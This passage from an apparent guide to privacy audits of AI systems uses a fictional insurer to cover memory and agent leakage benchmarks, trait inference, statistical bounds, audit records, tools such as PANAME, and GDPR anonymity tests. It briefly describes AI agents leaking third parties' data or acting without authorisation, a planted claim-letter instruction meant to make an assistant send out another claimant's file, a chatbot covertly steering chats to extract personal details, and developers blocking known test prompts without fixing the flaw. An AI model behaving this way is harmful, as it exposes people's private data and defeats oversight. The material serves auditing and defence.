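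Notes can also carry one person's data into work about another within the same account. A claims handler might discuss one claimant's depression in the morning and ask for a letter to another claimant in the afternoon. To test for this, the auditor mentions the first claimant's depression, then requests the letter and checks it for any trace of that fact.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models to measure how often stored memories from one part of a user's life wrongly influenced answers about another. The failure rate was highest, at 61%, for education memories and health questions. When memories were swapped at random between test cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which suggests that the stored memories caused most of them. The answers went to the user whose memories were stored, so many of these failures exposed nothing to a third party, but the same behaviour would leak personal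 data in a letter to someone else.

An assistant that ignored its memory would pass all these tests. *PersistBench* therefore also has 100 cases in which at least one memory is useful, compared with 200 that test for leakage between areas of life, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

### Tools and agents

An AI agent can read data and take actions in other programs, such as email, calendars and customer databases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warned on 4 December 2026, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*, that connecting an agent to private messages gives it access to very personal data on an unprecedented scale. The people who write to the account's owner probably don't know that an agent reads their messages. A test mailbox should therefore contain messages from invented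 third parties, and the auditor should score leaks of their data as well as the user's.

The regulator also said that several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages and had now committed not to. An auditor could check such a commitment by planting records in test mailboxes and looking for traces of them in the company's next model. But a small number of records may leave no detectable trace even if the model was trained on them, so a negative result would add little to an inspection of the company's training data.

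To test whether an agent passes on more than a task needs, the auditor writes down who is asking, who will receive the result, which details the recipient needs and which ones the agent must withhold. The agent doesn't see this list. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 936 tasks across 11 kinds of application. In one task, a recruiter asks for an email updating a manager on job candidates. The source documents include one candidate's disclosure of a criminal record, which the manager has no right to see. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included the disclosure in the email.

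A second model read the log of each run and had to name the leaked detail, its destination and the step at which it leaked. The researchers ran 12 agents five times on every task. An agent here means a model plus the framework, the software that runs it and connects it to tools. Four of them scored as follows:

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
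|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The first two rows use the same model in different frameworks, so an audit of one framework doesn't carry over to another. If each task had the same 32.5% chance of a leak in every run, 86% of tasks would leak at least once in five runs. Only 46% did, so leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore add new tasks before repeating old ones many times.

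These rates don't estimate everyday leakage, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked and reworded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for the source's exact words. People who checked 50 tasks agreed with the model's verdict in 92% of cases and with 94.3% of the choices of protected details. Some disagreements were about whether hotel staff may know a guest's preferences. Personal preferences leaked most often, at 84.7% compared with 17.1% for credit card details, so part of that gap may reflect a debatable rule.

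An agent can avoid leaks by telling the recipient almost nothing, so *CI-Work* (2026) gives each agent four items the recipient needs and four sensitive ones to withhold. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9% across models, and models that passed on more of the necessary items also tended to leak more.

The auditor should also check whether an agent confirms that a user has permission before opening a file. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) pairs each task with a twin in which the same request is authorised, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. Across all models, 32.8% of the runs without authorisation caused harm before the agent had seen enough evidence to decide. In more than 99% of runs, the agent read something before acting, so a log showing that it checked something is weak evidence that it checked the right record.

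An auditor could also adapt two tasks from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) for the insurer. In the first, an agent replies in a channel shared by two customers and must reveal nothing about one to the other. The insurer's version is an email thread that includes both drivers in an accident. In the second, a customer's email contains hidden instructions for the agent. The auditor could put a similar instruction in an invented claim letter and see whether the assistant sends out another claimant's file.

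When several agents share a task, personal data can leak between them without appearing in the final output. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation after sending the patient's entire medical record to another agent. In 4,979 runs with five models, all older than the current ones, sensitive data that the task didn't require appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9% of runs. An audit of final outputs alone would have missed about three in five of the leaking runs.

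Some of these are not leaks in the ordinary sense, since a message between two agents in one company may never reach an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues count such messages as leaks because the GDPR and US health privacy rules also limit internal use of personal data, and because the messages are often logged. An audit report should list internal and external leaks separately.

### Logs, shared links and staff use

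*AgentLeak* counts system logs and generated files among seven possible routes for a leak, but its large-scale measurements cover only the three above. There is little measured evidence on logs, although the exposed storage of 302.ai shows what can go wrong. In a simple test, the auditor types a unique invented name into a chat and then searches for it in the operator's logs, error reports, analytics tools, backups and support screens. For each copy, the auditor lists which staff and suppliers can open it and when the operator will delete it.

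If users can share a chat by link, the auditor opens the link in a browser that isn't logged in and checks whether search engines are allowed to list the page. The auditor tries the link again after the user has withdrawn it and deleted the chat. The link should show only what the user chose to share, so the test chat should include an uploaded file and a saved memory.

Personal data can also leave through tools that the organisation doesn't run. In *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (1 December 2026), the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, reported a series of data breaches in which employees had pasted or uploaded personal data into public AI tools. Most of the organisations had rules against this and had told their staff about them. The authority concluded that such rules are often not enough, and it will look for technical measures, along with controls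 such as logging and spot checks.

An auditor can test those measures with an invented claim letter. From an ordinary work computer, the auditor tries to paste it into a forbidden chatbot, upload it to an approved one, and send it through a browser extension, then records whether the system blocked each attempt, logged it or did neither. Blocking forbidden tools is not enough, because some reported breaches involved approved tools that staff were not allowed to use with personal data. The logs will contain whatever staff typed, so they need the same access test as the assistant's own logs.

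### Inferring traits from ordinary text

A system can also produce personal data that nobody stored or typed in. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. Comparing people inside and outside the training data would miss this problem, because no training record leaks.

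The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 profiles on the discussion site Reddit and labelled eight traits by hand, including age, income and place of residence. For each label, they rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard the trait was to infer. They kept the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and its first three guesses included the label in 95.2%.

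The researchers inferred these labels from the comments and the forums in which they appeared, so the score measures agreement with careful readers, who may also be wrong. Some traits are also easier to guess than others. GPT-4 matched 97.8% of labels for sex, where a coin flip would match about half, and 86.2% for location, where a random guess would almost always be wrong. The models date from 2023, and the larger versions of Llama 2 did better than the smaller ones, so an auditor should measure the current system rather than rely on these figures.

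For an audit, invented text solves the problem of uncertain labels, because the auditor decides the truth in advance. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether handlers can use the assistant to find out which claimants are pregnant. The auditor writes 100 letters that hint at a pregnancy without mentioning it, and 100 matching letters without the hint, then asks the assistant about each:

| Assistant's answer | Letters with a hint | Letters without a hint |
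|---|---|---|
| Says the claimant is probably pregnant | 45 | 5 |
| Gives no opinion or refuses | 40 | 90 |
| Says the claimant is probably not pregnant | 15 | 5 |

The assistant detects 45% of the hinted pregnancies with a false-positive rate of 5%. It also states an opinion about a claimant's health in 70 of the 200 cases, and all 70 matter for privacy, even when the opinion is wrong. The auditor should grade the hints by difficulty, as Staab and colleagues did, and check whether the assistant saves its guesses to its memory or the claim file.

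The same test can check whether removing names makes text safe to send to an outside model. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that deleted places, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Accuracy across traits fell from 85% to 44% for the easiest labels but only from 69% to 62% for the hardest, because their remaining clues lay in dialect and context.

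A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out clues about a user's personal details. In a simulation, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4 to hold a friendly conversation while secretly working out the other speaker's age, sex and place of residence. The other speaker was a second copy, told not to reveal these details. The first copy guessed 59% of them correctly. An auditor of a customer-facing assistant should therefore read the assistant's hidden instructions and count how often it asks for personal details that the customer's request doesn't require.

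## Judging the results and making the audit repeatable

Suppose the insurer has finished its tests and has these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chat window without retrieval, 3,000 random training letters, 100 outputs each | No account number or diagnosis for the right person |
| Same test on all 50 letters that the auditor marked as unusual, 1,000 outputs each | None |
| Probability scan of the weights, all 200,000 letters | 14 letters give an account number a probability of 0.1% or more; no control letter does |
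| Membership test on the weights, 2,000 training letters and 2,000 control letters | 300 training letters and 23 control letters flagged |
| Claims handler's account, 1,000 requests for colleagues' claims | 80 leaks before the filter, 8 after it |
| Pregnancy guesses, 100 letters with a hint and 100 without | 45 and 5 "probably pregnant" |

The insurer's managers will probably like the clean result from the chat window best, and it is the easiest one to misread.

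### What a clean result still allows

If a share $q$ of the letters leaked, a random sample of $n$ letters would miss all of them with probability $(1-q)^n$. The auditor looks for the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no leaks in 3,000 letters, the limit is 0.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 200 of the insurer's 200,000 letters leak personal data. A clean sample of 300 letters would raise that limit to 2,000 letters, and a clean sample of 30,000 would lower it to 20. If three of the 3,000 letters had leaked, the best estimate would be 200 leaking letters in total, with an upper limit of about 520.

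The scan of the weights found 14 letters at risk. This is consistent with the clean sample, because a random sample of 3,000 letters would miss all 14 about 81% of the time.

The limit of 200 also assumes that the test notices every letter that can leak. The auditor drew only 100 outputs per letter, so a rare leak would usually go unnoticed even in a letter that was in the sample:

| Share of outputs that contain the detail | Chance that 100 outputs reveal it | Leaking letters that the clean result still allows |
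|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 200 |
| 1% | 63% | 315 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,100 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 20,000 |

Even if a detail from a letter leaks in only one output out of 10,000, an attacker who asks 18,000 questions about that letter has an 83% chance of getting it. The auditor should therefore report the limit together with the number of outputs per letter.

With a fixed budget, testing more letters is usually better than drawing more outputs from each. The insurer paid for 300,000 outputs. If it had drawn 1,000 for each of 300 letters, finding no leaks would have been consistent with up to about 3,200 letters that leak in 0.1% of outputs, instead of 2,100.

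The formula holds only for a random sample, so the report has to list the results for the 50 unusual letters separately. The limit also applies to letters rather than people, so to make a claim about people, the auditor has to draw claimants at random and test every letter each one has on file.

### How many control letters a low error rate needs

The membership test needs a large control group for a similar reason. Two false alarms among the insurer's 2,000 control letters give a rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.36%. With 10,000 control letters, the auditor would expect ten false alarms, and the range would narrow to between 0.05% and 0.18%. If the test flagged 4% of training letters, a flag would multiply the odds of membership by between 11 and 330 with the small control group, and by between 22 and 83 with the large one. Even if there were no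 false alarms among 2,000 control letters, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%.

To reach 10,000 letters, the insurer would do better to hold out 10,000 claimants before the next fine-tuning than to take five letters from each of its 2,000 held-out claimants. Letters from the same person tend to resemble each other, so a test that wrongly flags one is likely to flag the others. If the insurer can't hold out that many claimants, *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use artificial records as non-members, which requires only part of the training data and no change to the model. The insurer would then have to run a word-count classifier on the letters first, because the test might detect only the generator's style.

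For now, the insurer reports the result at a false-positive rate near 1%, where it has 23 false alarms to count.

### Common errors and how to spot them

**Choosing the threshold on the test data.** An auditor who tries many thresholds on the same letters and keeps the best one will appear to find some leakage even in a model that leaks nothing. Setting the threshold on one group of letters and counting the results on another avoids this. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) provides a fixed procedure in which the auditor first picks a goal, such as a maximum false-positive rate. The insurer's auditor aimed for 1% using a separate set of control letters, then measured 1.15% on the 2,000 letters in the table. A small miss like this is normal, since the count on fresh letters would be exactly 20, or 1%, only about 9% of the time. A reader who sees a rate of exactly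 1% should therefore ask which letters the auditor used to set the threshold.

Software can choose the threshold without the auditor noticing. *PrivacyGuard*, Meta's audit toolkit, estimates epsilon at about 200 thresholds and returns the highest upper confidence limit. In one of Meta's tests on CIFAR-10, the 95% interval for epsilon at a single threshold ran from −0.75 to 1.76, which is compatible with no leakage. The upper limit may be useful as a cautious warning, but it is not a proven lower bound like the ones that planted records give.

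An audit that tries several attacks but reports only one can mislead. In Meta's tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the offline version of LiRA had an AUC of 0.53, RMIA 0.57 and the full version of LiRA 0.61. A report with only the offline result would suggest that the model hardly leaks. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) examines why attacks disagree about the same records and why some miss extremely vulnerable ones. Two attacks with similar averages may therefore identify different people as vulnerable.

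The report should have a row for every attack, including those that failed or that the auditor abandoned. A reader can compare these rows with the audit plan and the log of runs. To report the strongest attack fairly, the auditor can pick it on half of the letters and measure it on the other half. For a verdict on a single letter, the auditor can divide the permitted error by the number of attacks. With 20 attacks and an overall limit of 5%, the limit for each attack is 0.25%.

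**Averages can hide a few exposed people.** The insurer's scan found 14 exposed letters out of 200,000, or 0.007%. If the insurer had also trained on 800,000 routine payment reminders, the figure would drop to 0.0014%, although the 14 letters would be just as exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* makes this point about studies of privacy defences, whose results can look arbitrarily better if researchers add safe records to the dataset.

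The AUC has the same weakness. A test that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else has an AUC of 0.505. Golbari and colleagues also saw the opposite case, in which an attack based on gradient size had a competitive AUC but failed at low false-positive rates.

*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) selects the records that look vulnerable and measures the attack on those alone, since a real attacker would probably go after a few easy targets instead of everyone. An auditor can run this test in addition to testing a random sample. The report should include the highest values and the number of people above a threshold set in advance, with separate figures for rare records. Readers can't tell from a mean or an AUC alone whether anyone is badly exposed.

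A failed membership attack can't prove a claim of differential privacy, as noted in slides published by Criteo AI Lab (2025), and a failed extraction test doesn't prove safety either. In both cases, the attack may have been too weak to detect leakage.

The auditor can at least show what the attack can find by running it on a model that is known to leak. The insurer fine-tunes a copy of its model with 600 invented letters, of which 200 appear once, 200 appear ten times and 200 appear 50 times. Suppose the chat-window test recovers 2, 90 and 180 account numbers from these three groups. The attack works on details the model has seen many times, so the clean result on real letters is good evidence about repeated details. It is much weaker evidence about details that occur once, because the auditor can't tell whether the model didn't retain the other 198 numbers or the attack failed to extract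 them. If a report doesn't include this check, its readers can't tell whether a clean result means that the model is safe or that the test script is broken.

### Grading the findings

Which findings to fix first depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, how much effort it takes, how sensitive the data are, and how many people they concern.

Likelihood and effort should be judged together. A leak that appears in 0.5% of outputs takes about 200 questions on average to find, which is trivial for an attacker who can ask 18,000 but a serious obstacle for one who can ask only ten. Effort also includes access, money, skill and prior knowledge. CNIL (2025) similarly asked respondents to a questionnaire on AI models to describe the type of attacker behind each threat, and the attacker's motives, aims, financial and technical resources, and access to the data and the model.

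For the insurer, whose service allows 200 questions a day, the auditor could define three levels of effort:

- **Low:** an ordinary account gets the data within a day's 200 questions.
- **Medium:** an ordinary account needs up to 18,000 questions, or the attacker must know something that few people know.
- **High:** the attacker needs the weights, or more than 18,000 questions.

The auditor also sorts the harm into three levels. Diagnoses, criminal records and similar data count as high, bank and contact details as medium, and a policy number or the mere fact of being a customer as low. If more than 100 people are affected, the harm moves up one level. A small number of affected people never lowers the level, because a leaked diagnosis is just as harmful to a person when nobody else's data leaks.

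| Harm | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Critical | Serious | Moderate |
| Medium | Serious | Moderate | Minor |
| Low | Moderate | Minor | Minor |

The insurer's worst finding is in the retrieval system. In 8 of 1,000 requests, a claims handler gets a detail from a colleague's claim, sometimes a diagnosis. This would be a critical finding even if a better filter cut the rate to 5 in 1,000, so the insurer has to fix the permission check.

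The 14 letters from the scan belong to six claimants, whose account numbers appear in many replies. The auditor drew another 1,000 outputs for each letter through the chat window and got none of the numbers, so an attacker would probably need the weights to extract them. The finding is minor as long as the weights stay on the insurer's servers. It would become serious if the insurer published them, because anyone could then download the model and find the numbers with little effort.

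The membership result is minor as well, since the attack needs the weights and reveals only that someone made a claim. An addiction clinic with the same figures would have to treat the harm as high.

The pregnancy guesses are harder to grade. They involve health data and need only one question, so they are critical under the table. But the handler who asks is usually allowed to read the letter and could notice the hint without help. The auditor might therefore lower the grade to serious, and should record why. The grade should go back up if the assistant can run the same question over thousands of letters and return a list of names.

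The cut-offs in this scheme are conventions, and another auditor could set the line at 20 people instead of 100. The report should therefore give the underlying figures next to each grade, and the auditor should fix the cut-offs before seeing any results. The auditor gives the clean test through the chat window no grade and reports it as an upper limit.

### What the audit record contains

Two careful auditors can honestly report very different extraction rates for the same model. Meta's researchers tested Pythia-12B on 10,000 Enron emails, giving it the first 50 tokens of each and checking whether it produced the next 50. When the model always took the most probable token, it reproduced the passage exactly in 4.9% of cases, or 6.45% under a looser rule that allowed small differences. When it chose at random among its 40 most probable tokens, these figures fell to 2% and 3%. The researchers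 also calculated the exact probabilities under this second setting and found that 1.4% of passages had more than an even chance of appearing in a single attempt, while 6.8% had a chance above 1%.

The researchers were partly following the method of Hayes and colleagues, but could not be sure that they had matched it, because the earlier paper doesn't fully describe how its authors filtered and sampled the emails. An audit record should spare the next auditor this problem:

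| Item | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Checksum of the fine-tuned weights, a short code that changes if the file does; exact version of the base model |
| System | Versions of the hidden instructions, filter, search index and permission rules |
| Dates | Start and end of every run |
| Access | Accounts used and their rights; whether the auditor had token probabilities or weights |
| Data | Numbers of the sampled letters and controls, the rules for excluding letters, and the method of drawing them |
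| Prompts | Full wording and languages; for openings of real letters, the letter number and length |
| Settings | Temperature, limits on token choice, output length, number of outputs, random seeds |
| Code | Versions of the test scripts and of every library they use |
| Matching rules | The rule for each type of detail, with the date of any change |
| Attacks | Everything tried, including failures and unplanned tests |
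| Raw counts | Hits and attempts for training letters and controls, as well as percentages |
| People | Who tested, for whom they work, their skills and the days they spent |

The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices. The same seed should normally give the same outputs if the weights, software and hardware are also the same, but results will vary with new seeds. If an account number appeared in 12 of 1,000 outputs, a repeat of the test would usually find it between 3 and 21 times, so a result in that range doesn't suggest a mistake.

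The last row of the table matters most when an audit finds no leaks, because finding nothing after two days is weaker evidence that the system doesn't leak personal data than finding nothing after two months.

Good software saves much of this automatically. The National University of Singapore's Privacy Meter reads the model, the data and the type of attack from a configuration file. It saves a description of each trained model, the list of members, each record's scores, the error curves and a log of running times, according to *privacy-meter*, the software's index page on Ecosyste.ms. Another auditor can use the saved scores to recompute every error rate at a different threshold. *PrivacyGuard* also keeps the attack separate from the analysis, so an auditor can apply a stricter matching rule to stored outputs without querying the model again.

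A second person should then use the record to repeat a small part of the audit, such as 50 letters, without help from the first. This quickly reveals missing entries.

### Hosted models that change

The insurer can keep a copy of its model's weights and repeat the scan in two years. An auditor often can't repeat a test on a model that another company hosts, because the provider can withdraw the model or update it, sometimes without changing its name.

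The auditor can detect many changes the provider makes during the audit by sending a fixed set of, say, 50 harmless prompts at temperature zero at the start, once a day and at the end. A few differences between answers may be due to the provider's hardware. If most of the answers change on the same day, the provider has probably changed something, and the auditor should report the results from before and after that day separately, because combined results would not describe either version of the system. If the interface returns token probabilities, the auditor can compare those to detect smaller changes.

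When the provider offers a dated version of the model, the auditor should use it and record its name. Once the provider retires that version, nobody can repeat the audit exactly, and the saved outputs and counts are the only evidence of how the model behaved. A new test would measure a different model, so it could not confirm or refute the old result.

A company that holds its own model weights can have the same problem with another part of its system. If the insurer's filter were a language model run by an outside supplier, an update by that supplier could suddenly raise the leak rate from 8 per 1,000 requests towards 80.

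### When to test again

The type of change determines which tests the insurer has to repeat:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New fine-tuning, or a new base model | Repeat all tests |
| New filter, hidden instructions, search index or permission rules | Repeat the tests through the interface |
| New tool or data source | Test requests across the boundary, using invented people in the new source |
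| Publication or theft of the weights | Grade the old findings again |
| A newly published attack | Run it on the stored model |
| A claimant's request for deletion | Test that claimant's details with several thousand outputs |
| A complaint about a leak | Repeat the reported prompt first, then vary it |

The insurer should also set a date for the next full audit, for example in a year, because attacks improve even if the system stays the same.

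A retest should start with the prompts that produced leaks last time, with the same settings. But developers can make a known prompt fail without fixing the cause, for instance by blocking its exact wording, so about half of the retest should be new prompts for the same weakness. If only the new prompts produce leaks, the developers have blocked the old ones without fixing the weakness. The auditor should also draw some new letters, especially if the insurer has used the results on the old ones to decide which letters to remove from training.

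### Storing what the tests extract

A more complete record tends to contain more personal data. The plan for the insurer's audit was to delete an extracted text once a second person had confirmed the match, but deleting it makes the finding harder for anyone else to check.

The insurer has its own weights, so it can resolve this by keeping the letter number, prompt template, settings and seed, which an authorised person can use to regenerate the output. An auditor of a hosted model can't do this and may need to keep some outputs. These should be in an encrypted store with a short list of people who can open it, a log of each access and a deletion date.

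The auditor might also store a hash of each extracted number instead of the number itself, to check whether the same number appears in a retest. An ordinary hash is a code that anyone can compute from the number but can't directly reverse. It gives short numbers little protection, because a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because it also depends on a secret key held elsewhere.

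Prompts, membership labels and scores can be personal data too. A file of membership labels for the addiction clinic's model would list the clinic's patients.

Personal data can also leak during the tests. Many people reach AI models through routers, which pass each request to one of several providers. According to *Un chercheur sème 2 millions de « canaris »*, a researcher put two million tracking tokens and fake credentials into prompts for various AI services, and found that many routers, hosts and other intermediaries logged or stole the data in breach of their own privacy policies. An auditor should send real letters only to a model on controlled servers, and use invented ones for every test that passes through a third party.

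### PANAME

Through PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), French public bodies are trying to make such audits cheaper and more uniform. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), which announced the project, PEReN, the French government's unit for digital regulation, would write most of the software. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, would contribute its knowledge of attacks on computer systems, a research project led by the institute Inria would provide the scientific direction, and CNIL would steer the project and supply the legal framework.

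The first version, which the partners published as open-source software in December 2026, covers five steps, as Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports:

1. **Connect to the model.** PANAME works with interfaces in the style of OpenAI's, with language models in the GGUF file format, and with TorchClassifier models, which are classifiers built with the PyTorch software.
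2. **Set up the dataset.** For a membership test, this means records from inside and outside the training data.
3. **Run the attacks.** These include membership inference, reconstruction and attribute inference, with black-box or white-box access.
4. **Calculate the risk measures.**
5. **Generate a report.**

The insurer could put its model behind an OpenAI-style interface or convert the weights to GGUF, a format developers often use for copies with parameters rounded to save memory. The rounding could change how much personal data the model leaks, so the auditor should test the copy the insurer uses or record the difference.

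Before the release, about thirty companies volunteered to try PANAME, each running the tests on its own models. CNIL had opened the trial to public and private organisations in the EU, without payment. Such a trial can test whether the software fits into companies' systems, but not how many leaks it misses, because nobody knows the full extent of the leakage in those companies' models. Planted records would help to measure the missed leaks. The partners also plan a scientific challenge and a practical workshop in early 2027.

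The partners warn that a negative result can't definitively rule out a leak. The listed attacks concern training data, so the insurer would still need separate tests for its claims database, memory and tools, where its most serious problem was. PANAME runs the attacks and reports the results, but the auditor still decides which letters to draw, how many controls to hold out and what counts as a leak. A developer could adjust a model until it passes the attacks in a public tool, so auditors should add at least one attack that the developer hasn't tuned the model against.

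### Other software

Several other open-source tools overlap with PANAME:

| Tool | Developer | Most useful for | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Meter | National University of Singapore | Membership tests, including near-copies of training records; lower bounds on epsilon | Models trained elsewhere need a particular file structure |
| *PrivacyGuard* | Meta | Extraction probabilities for language models; LiRA and RMIA; epsilon from one training run | Its headline epsilon is an upper confidence limit |
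| LeakPro | AI Sweden and partners | Synthetic data, model inversion, and training shared between organisations | Fewer tests for some of its example uses |
| DP-Auditorium | Researchers including Kong and Muñoz Medina | Finding errors in differential privacy code | Needs tens of runs of the method under test |

Duan and colleagues found that ordinary membership tests can miss a training text that has been changed slightly, and Privacy Meter's test for near-copies addresses this weakness. Before relying on any of these tools, an auditor should check that somebody still maintains it, because libraries for language models change quickly and old code stops working. When Ecosyste.ms checked Privacy Meter in September 2025, its code had last changed that April.

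According to Ecosyste.ms' *LeakPro*, the tool gives the simulated attacker more information than a real one would normally have, to allow for stronger attacks in the future. Its results are therefore better suited to an upper estimate of the risk than to judging what a claimant could do today. LeakPro summarises its results in a PDF report, and its examples include a model that predicts how long patients stay in hospital. Organisations that already check statistical tables for identifiable people before releasing them can extend this kind of check to trained models with the tools listed in Ecosyste.ms' *sacro-ml*.

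The insurer could use *PrivacyGuard* to scan its letters, PANAME to run membership tests and produce a standard report, and its own scripts for the claims database. If two tools give different results for the same attack, the auditor should compare their matching rules, thresholds and reference models before concluding that either is wrong.

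## Using the results under the GDPR

The insurer's claim letters, its claims database and its customers' chats are personal data whatever the audit finds. The audit helps settle whether the fine-tuned model is personal data too. If it is, the insurer needs a legal basis for keeping, using or sharing the weights, and it has to answer requests from the people whose data the weights contain. If the model is anonymous, neither duty applies to the weights.

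### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The EDPB set out the test in December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. Some models fail it by design. The EDPB gives the examples of a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model meant to answer questions with personal data from its training set. For any other model trained on personal data, two things must both be very unlikely:

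- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only some of the time.
- Someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

The EDPB requires the likelihood of leakage to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, considering all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, but it gives no percentage. According to its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice disregards a means of identification if it is practically impossible, takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is illegal. The EDPB adds that illegality is not a reason to disregard a means if there is evidence that people are likely to break the law.

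The insurer's model fails the test. Anyone with the weights and the opening of one of the 14 letters from the scan could expect to produce the account number in that letter within about 1,000 attempts, which takes about a second. The model is therefore not anonymous for the six claimants concerned, so it is not anonymous at all. Finding no leaks through the chat window doesn't change this, because the test also covers direct access to the weights, which the insurer's staff have.

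If the insurer retrained the model without the 14 letters and a new scan found nothing, the membership test would still be a problem. If half of an attacker's candidates were training letters, 93% of the letters the test flagged would be training letters. The insurer could reasonably argue that anyone who can run the test already has the letter and so knows about the claim. The addiction clinic could not make that argument. The EDPB leaves such cases to regulators.

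The EDPB lists attribute inference, membership inference, exfiltration (copying data out of a system), regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction as examples of attacks to test. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack. The insurer ran no inversion or reconstruction tests, so even if it had passed every test it ran, it would have to explain why those attacks don't matter for its model.

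The EDPB also lists the documents that a regulator should ideally find:

| Document | The insurer's version |
|---|---|
| The data protection impact assessment (DPIA), or the reasons for not doing one | The DPIA for the claims assistant |
| Advice from the data protection officer | Comments on the audit plan and the results |
| Measures taken at the design stage, with the threat model and risk assessment behind them, for each source of training data | The table of four attackers; the rules for selecting letters |
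| Measures at later stages that reduced the personal data in the model or checked for it | Removal of duplicates; the scan of the weights |
| Evidence of resistance to attack, including the ratio of training data to parameters, measures of the likelihood of identification, and who tested what, when and how | The audit record, with failed attacks and raw counts |
| Information for organisations that use the model and for the people concerned, including the remaining risks | A summary for claims handlers and a notice for claimants |

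No single piece of evidence proves that a model is anonymous. But if a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the anonymization measures worked, it can find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the model leaks nothing.

### CNIL's procedure

CNIL has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure with two routes, the first of which is for models. Whoever trains a model on personal data analyses its status by checking for the warning signs and then, in most cases, running attacks. If the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, the provider keeps the analysis and shows it to CNIL on request. The insurer has to do this analysis for its fine-tuned model because it chose the letters and the purpose.

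The second route is for systems built on a model that is not anonymous. Suppose a company builds a recipe assistant on a public model that has memorised some people's phone numbers. If the company can stop users from extracting those numbers, the use of its assistant could fall outside the GDPR. CNIL requires that users have no way to reach the model directly or rebuild it from the assistant's answers. The company can also restrict access, change the outputs, encrypt the model, log its use and require strong authentication. CNIL always requires such systems to be tested with attacks, which may include attempts to obtain the model itself.

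| Outcome of the analysis | What follows, according to CNIL |
|---|---|
| The model is anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to the model or to a system based only on it. Sharing the analysis with users is good practice. |
| The model is not anonymous, but the system resists the attacks | The use of the system can fall outside the GDPR. CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check this. |
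| Neither the model nor the system passes | Everyone who handles or uses them has duties under the GDPR, including a legal basis, information for the people concerned, respect for their rights, and security. |
| The provider wrongly concluded that the GDPR didn't apply | The provider stops the leak and checks for a data breach. CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model. |

The second route doesn't help the insurer, because its assistant searches the claims database, so each chat about a claim involves personal data even if the model reveals none. The recipe company still holds a model containing phone numbers, so it has to protect the weights and can't pass them on as if they were anonymous.

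### Whether a language model stores personal data

By contrast, the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that the models split text into tokens, and that a fragment such as "Ber" identifies nobody. On its account, training turns the relationships between tokens into weights, in which nobody can look up a record. When a model writes someone's name and date of birth, the authority said, it composes new text from probabilities, and a correct answer may be chance. The authority also doubted that extraction attacks were practical enough to count as means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

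Hamburg's data protection authority applied the GDPR to training and to a system's inputs and outputs. But it concluded that people can't direct access or erasure requests at the model, and that unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

According to the EDPB, whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone can extract a person's data from its parameters with reasonable means, regardless of format. A compressed file can also hold personal data without containing readable names.

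The experimental evidence supports the EDPB on this point. Llama 3.1 70B could not have reproduced nearly all of a Harry Potter book by chance, and GPT-2 output one person's contact details, which suggests that memorization is not limited to famous books.

Hamburg's arguments about chance and effort also have some support. Luo and colleagues found that prompts often gave away most of the answer, and Hayes and colleagues found that extraction can take a great many attempts. These findings are good reasons not to assume that every model trained on personal data still contains some of it, and the EDPB doesn't assume this. But they don't show that all such models are free of personal data.

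The disagreement has the largest consequences when a developer trained a model unlawfully. Under Hamburg's view, other companies could use the model without concern for its origin. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
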